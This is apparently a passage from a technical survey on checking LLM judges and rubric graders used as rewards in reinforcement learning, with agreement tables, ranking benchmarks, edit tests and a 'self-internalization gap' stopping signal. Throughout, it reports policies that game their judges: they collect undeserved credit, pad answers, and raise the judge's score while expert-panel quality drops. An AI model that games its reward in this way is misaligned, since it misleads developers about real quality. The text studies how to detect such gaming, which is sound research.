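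Training raises whatever score it optimizes. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compares the rubric to a referee whose score will rise whether the policy has improved or has only learned the referee's quirks. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score peaked at or next to the final checkpoint, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

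Scoring new prompts with the same grader is only weak evidence that the grader works. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) relied mainly on this check and found that reward on held-out prompts rose along with training reward. This suggests the policy did not just memorize the training prompts, but a policy that has learned to exploit a judge can do so on new prompts too. The paper acknowledges that it did not measure agreement with people or other judges.

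### Agreement on single criteria

The easiest useful check is to compare the judge's verdicts with those of people or a stronger panel on the same answers and criteria. A common measure is macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of criteria actually met that the judge marks "met"). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge can't score well by marking every criterion "met".

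Mahmoud and colleagues calibrated their panel against medical and science experts, using 100 prompts and about 3,200 labeled verdicts per domain.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, the weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Panel, counting only unanimous rejections as "not met" | 80.5 | 80.3 |

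The three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, within the range of agreement between human graders, but the strong training judge did just as well. The experts' labels therefore don't show that the panel is more accurate than that judge, so its value as a check comes from being a separate set of models. The experts labeled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, under different rubrics from those used in training, and none of the answers came from a policy that had learned to get high scores from a judge.

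The direction of a judge's errors matters as well as their number. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-5-mini agreed with the panel on 91.0% of verdicts and GPT-OSS-20B on 90.4%. But GPT-5-mini gave undeserved credit in 7.7% of its verdicts, compared with 5.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. A policy can learn to collect undeserved credit, so GPT-5-mini may be the worse choice despite its slightly higher agreement.

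A grader can also do well on average but poorly on some criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main evaluator in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, came close to the average physician over all 34 consensus criteria, but on the four criteria for complex responses it scored 0.45, compared with 0.57 for the physicians. A developer who moves weight to particular criteria should measure agreement on those criteria separately.

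Ryu and colleagues chose their training judge by comparing five candidates with the majority verdict of three frontier models. They picked Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had the highest average correlation with that verdict, 0.714 across five kinds of judgment. Its correlation was 0.853 for overall preference and 0.719 for whether an answer meets a criterion, but only 0.534 for whether a sentence is necessary. A larger Qwen model did better on criteria and necessity but much worse on factual correctness. The sample was only 40 answers. If each answer supplied one preference verdict, the 95% interval around 0.853 runs from about 0.74 to 0.92, which includes the preference correlations of all five candidates.

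Agreement tests can catch judge errors but not rubric faults, because they take the criteria as given and don't use the weights to rank answers. In the test question, the wrong answer ranked first even though all ten verdicts were correct.

### Better agreement, worse policy

More accurate verdicts don't reliably produce a better policy either. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with judges of different sizes. Most of the judges were probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a language model's internal activity instead of its written output. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels and graded the final policies on science rubrics.

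| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1) | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | **0.643** |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | **0.864** | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Training against the most accurate judge produced the worst policy. The larger probes gave the policy's answers more extreme scores, which may have left too little difference between scores within each group for GRPO to use. A developer can check for this before training by sampling groups of answers and measuring how much the rewards vary within each group.

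Studies differ on how much the choice of judge matters. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained one model with five judges, and the results varied substantially. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge. *QUBRIC* (2026), however, obtained policies of similar quality from three judges, including a 32-billion-parameter model and a frontier model. One of the three rewarded longer answers, and the policy trained with it hit the length limit more often.

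A criterion can help even if many of its verdicts are wrong. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the criterion about answering the question and staying in scope improved the medical policy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the training judge's "unmet" verdicts on that criterion for the untrained model's answers and considered 52.0% of them unwarranted.

### Ranking pairs that separate substance from style

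The result of a ranking test on held-out pairs of answers depends on the weights, so the test can show that minor criteria together outweigh the key step. The pairs have to separate substance from style, because if the better answers also tend to be longer, a grader that rewards length will pass.

RM-Bench has easy pairs, where style favors the better answer, and hard pairs, where style favors the worse one. A developer needs the results for both, because the length regression described earlier only traded accuracy on one kind for accuracy on the other. RewardBench 2 makes the choice harder by setting one good answer against three worse ones, and it uses prompts that earlier benchmarks had not.

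*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,147 pairs selected for their complex requests and misleading surface features. Experts wrote criteria for each pair from the instructions alone, and machine-written criteria did considerably worse. A developer can test weights on the sound expert criteria, then repeat the test with machine-written ones to see how much of the error comes from the criteria.

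These benchmarks overlap. According to *Rubricon* (2026), RubricBench draws its pairs from datasets that include RewardBench 2, HelpSteer3 and PPE. A developer who tunes weights on RewardBench 2 and confirms them on RubricBench may be testing on some of the same answers used for tuning.

### Whether benchmark scores predict training results

Most of the evidence on this question concerns reward models that compare whole answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that accuracy on a reward model benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for good training. Its scores are a good guide when a developer uses the reward model to pick the best of several finished answers, but results in reinforcement learning also depend on the training setup. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites several studies in which benchmark scores and training results did not correlate, and links this to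 reward models that generalize poorly or rely on irrelevant features.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two graders, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. Each was used in an otherwise identical training run. Reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

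The two graders differed in their reasons. Both write an explanation before choosing an answer, and Lai and colleagues checked whether that explanation matched a reference explanation. They call a correct choice with the wrong reason spuriously correct, as when a grader prefers the more sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices were spurious, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. If *A* is the ordinary accuracy and *S* the spurious share, the share of pairs that a grader gets right for the right reason is

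$$F=A\,(1-S)$$

which gives 30.6% for RRM-32B and 44.5% for Qwen3-14B.

Across all the graders used to train policies, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policies' average performance, depending on the benchmark. For *F* it was 0.92 to 0.96. But the comparison apparently covers only seven graders. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.9, while 0.95 is compatible with 0.7 to 0.99. The high correlation for *F* is therefore much better established than the low one for accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote most of the reference explanations and judged the matches, so *F* also partly measures similarity to Gemini.

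The same check is easier with a rubric grader, because a developer can list which criteria put the better answer ahead in each pair that the grader ranks correctly. If the 9% answer beats the 90% answer only because it has headings, the weights are wrong even though the ranking is correct.

A ranking test still misses behavior that appears only during training. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), accuracy on benchmark answers can be misleading when those answers differ from the policy's own. Testing on pairs of the current policy's answers to its training prompts avoids this problem, but someone has to label the pairs, and label new ones whenever the policy has changed much.

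### Repeating the edit tests

Edit tests show what a grader rewards, so a developer can run the same edits before and after an adjustment. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this for its protocol-level rubrics. Adding a needless high-risk test raised the reward by 0.3 points under the weighted sum but lowered it by 5.8 under the new rubrics. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points under the weighted sum and by 2.2 under the new rubrics. The adjustment therefore corrected the reward for needless tests far better than it corrected the weak penalty for missing advice.

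These tests can show that a grader rewards a particular surface feature or fails to penalize a particular omission. They miss any exploit the tester hasn't thought of. Repeating them on answers from the trained policy helps, because patterns in those answers suggest new edits to try.

### Training and scoring on other criteria

A short training run is the first check that lets the policy find weaknesses in the grader. The developer trains one policy with the old grader and one with the new, then scores both on criteria that neither training run used. This catches a policy that has learned to satisfy its rubric without otherwise improving, but only if the held-out criteria cover what failed to improve.

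The evaluation judge should come from a different family than the training judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the training judge's family measured less than a third of the loss in appropriateness that DeepSeek-V4-Pro measured. Different judges' scores also aren't on the same scale, as GPT-5.6-luna gave the untrained model 33.7 and DeepSeek gave it 54.1.

The ranking of the methods was more consistent between judges, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-luna over eleven models. Both ranked every changed combining rule above the weighted sum. But DeepSeek scored protocol-level rubrics slightly above word-for-word grouping, and GPT-5.6-luna reversed that order. A second judge therefore provides good evidence of a difference between graders only when the difference is large.

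The held-out criteria also have to stay separate from the training rubric. The added criterion about answering the question and staying in scope nearly duplicates the physicians' consensus criteria, so the paper doesn't count it as part of its method, even though adding it improved the score under every combining rule tested.

### The self-internalization gap

Regrading every checkpoint with a panel is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, a judge-free signal that measures how closely the policy's ordinary behavior resembles its behavior when it is given the rubric.

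At each checkpoint, they put the criteria in the policy's instructions and sampled *K* = 10 answers for each of *n* = 300 prompts. The same policy then computed how probable each answer *o<sub>ij</sub>* was with the rubric in view and without it. If ℓ<sup>cond</sup> and ℓ<sup>prompt</sup> are the average log-probabilities per token in those two cases, the gap is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij})-\ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{ij})\big]$$

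The gap Δ is normally negative because the answers come from the policy when it is given the rubric. A value of −0.2 means that providing the rubric makes each token about 1.22 times as probable on average (*e*<sup>0.2</sup>). As Δ rises towards zero, what the policy writes without the rubric becomes more like what it writes with it.

Rubric-guided answers work as a target because the model does well when it can read the criteria. In medicine, the untrained model earned 75% of the panel's points with the rubric in its instructions and 25% without it. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 38%. The rubric-guided answers didn't get worse during training, so a smaller gap meant that ordinary answers were improving.

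In each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the gap's performance as a stopping rule is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. In the weak-judge medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping at the gap's peak left the panel's score at most 0.13 percentage points below its best. Stopping at the peak of the training judge's score left it 0.45 to 1.81 points below.

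Length doesn't seem to explain the signal. Medical answers grew more under the weak judge (to 4.1 times their original length) than under the strong one (2.8 times), yet the gap kept closing only under the strong one.

The gap can show that a policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria and is exploiting the judge instead, so it can help decide when to stop a run. It can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself. Under the strong judge in medicine, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the panel without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The gap also can't show which set of weights is right, because the instructions for the rubric-guided answers list the criteria without their weights.

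### Comparison without the rubric

Judges can catch faults that no criterion mentions, such as padding, by comparing the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's without seeing the rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* used a version of this check in which two judges rated answers one at a time, from 1 to 10, with access to a reference answer. Both rated every rubric-trained policy above its counterpart trained on retrieval alone. The judges' instructions named correctness, completeness and relevance but not length, so a padded answer might still have scored well.

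Which model wins can depend on the judge. In the science domain of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the untrained model won 1.2% of decided pairs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and 90.3% with GPT-5.6-luna. Decided pairs exclude ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, which makes the disagreement look somewhat larger than it was. Of 300 pairs, DeepSeek chose the trained model in 262 and the untrained one in 3. GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 151 and the trained one in 15, and left 134 undecided.

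As described earlier, DeepSeek's overall preference gave more weight to completeness than to avoiding padding. A judge without a rubric still weights criteria, and its weights are harder to inspect than a rubric's. When DeepSeek judged criteria separately on the same prompts, its ratings showed that training had lowered the share of answers free of repetition and padding by 35 to 36 percentage points, and the share that suited the person asking by 14 to 18. The share that opened by addressing the main request rose by 1 point.

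The judging instructions change those weights. Ryu and colleagues compared five rewards that count unnecessary or false content, using two sets of instructions. The table gives each policy's win rate against the untrained model.

| Reward | RubricHub, original instructions | RubricHub, second set | HealthBench, original instructions | HealthBench, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORK (β = 1) | **68.0** | 84.8 | **74.1** | 88.6 |
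| Overall preference | 65.4 | 80.8 | 71.6 | **89.4** |
| Direct precision | 44.0 | 84.6 | 63.4 | 87.3 |
| Precision criteria written before training | 20.7 | **88.6** | 32.6 | 80.3 |
| Precision criteria rewritten during training | 14.3 | 65.2 | 14.0 | 53.4 |

FORK ranked first on both prompt sets under the original instructions, but on neither under the second set of instructions. The reward with criteria written in advance moved from fourth to first on RubricHub. Its answers were almost twice as long as FORK's, and the original instructions called for strict grading of long answers with errors. Only direct precision (third) and the criteria rewritten during training (last) kept the same rank throughout.

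Comparing two graders under the same judge is safer than relying on one win rate. In medicine, the two judges disagreed about whether the policy trained on protocol-level rubrics beat the untrained model, but under both judges that policy had a higher win rate against the untrained model than the policy trained on the weighted sum did.

### Expert review

Only people can catch an error that all the judging models share. Xie and colleagues ran a small blind audit of the policy trained with their 1.7-billion-parameter probe. Human reviewers preferred it to the untrained model in 72 of 100 pairs, and GPT-4o's rubric scores were higher for it in 80. Excluding ties, the reviewers and GPT-4o agreed on 69 of 72 pairs. The audit supports using GPT-4o as a grader for this purpose, but the reviewers were members of the research team, so it isn't an outside expert's opinion of the science.

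Experts can miss faults too, especially in long answers outside their specialty, and they disagree with one another. A single expert's opinion is therefore noisy, and the average physician's agreement score on the HealthBench criteria was only 0.65. A sample of 100 pairs also leaves wide uncertainty, since a 72% win rate has a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 81%.

If expert time is limited, experts could sensibly review pairs on which the model judges disagree, such as the science answers above, and a random sample of pairs on which they agree. The random sample matters because the judges can agree by making the same error.

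### Seeds, shared biases and reused test sets

Training the same model again with a different random seed can change the result as much as the new grader does. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the protocol-trained policy was compared on GPQA-Diamond with a policy trained on the weighted sum. It scored 3.5 and 5.6 points lower with two seeds and 6.6 points higher with a third. Three runs with that much variation leave a 95% interval of about 16 points on either side of the average. The results were steadier when averaged over seven benchmarks, where the protocol-trained policy led by 1.3 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.4. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once per configuration and calculated their intervals by resampling the test prompts, which doesn't capture differences between training runs.

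Adding judges reduces errors only if the judges err on different verdicts. If three judges each err independently on 10% of verdicts, their majority errs on 2.8%, but if they all err on the same verdicts, it still errs on 10%. In Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts. The members may agree because they are accurate or because they share habits, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule out that the panel shares faults with the training judges.

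A model's scores can also be biased toward policies trained on rubrics it wrote. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the protocol-level rubrics and then scored the policies trained on them. As a check, the paper used rubrics written by a Doubao model instead, and appropriateness fell from 39.8 to 38.1 with the same seed. This suggests that the overlap had little effect, though it rests on one run.

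Reusing a validation set produces false improvements even with a perfect judge. Suppose a developer tries 20 sets of weights, each of which ranks 70% of pairs correctly in the long run. On a set of 200 pairs, chance alone gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. If the 20 results were independent, the best would look about 6 points better than it is. Results on the same pairs are correlated, so the actual overestimate is smaller, but most reported gains from better weights are only a few points. Yang and colleagues chose two settings of their pairwise weighting method separately for each benchmark, which carries this risk.

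The usual safeguard is to tune the grader on one set of prompts and keep another sealed for a single final test. Stating the expected result in advance also helps. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* registered a prediction that protocol-level rubrics would lead by at least 10 points under a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model and by at least 5 under a strong one. The leads were 11.1 and 4.3, so the second part of the prediction failed. The paper then limited its claim to settings where the policy still learns, and noted that this limit was set after the results were known.

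A developer should save the answers along with the scores. *QUBRIC* used Claude Sonnet 4 as the evaluation judge for its main results, and the provider has since retired that model. Anyone who wants to compare a new grader with those results now has to regrade the old answers with another judge.
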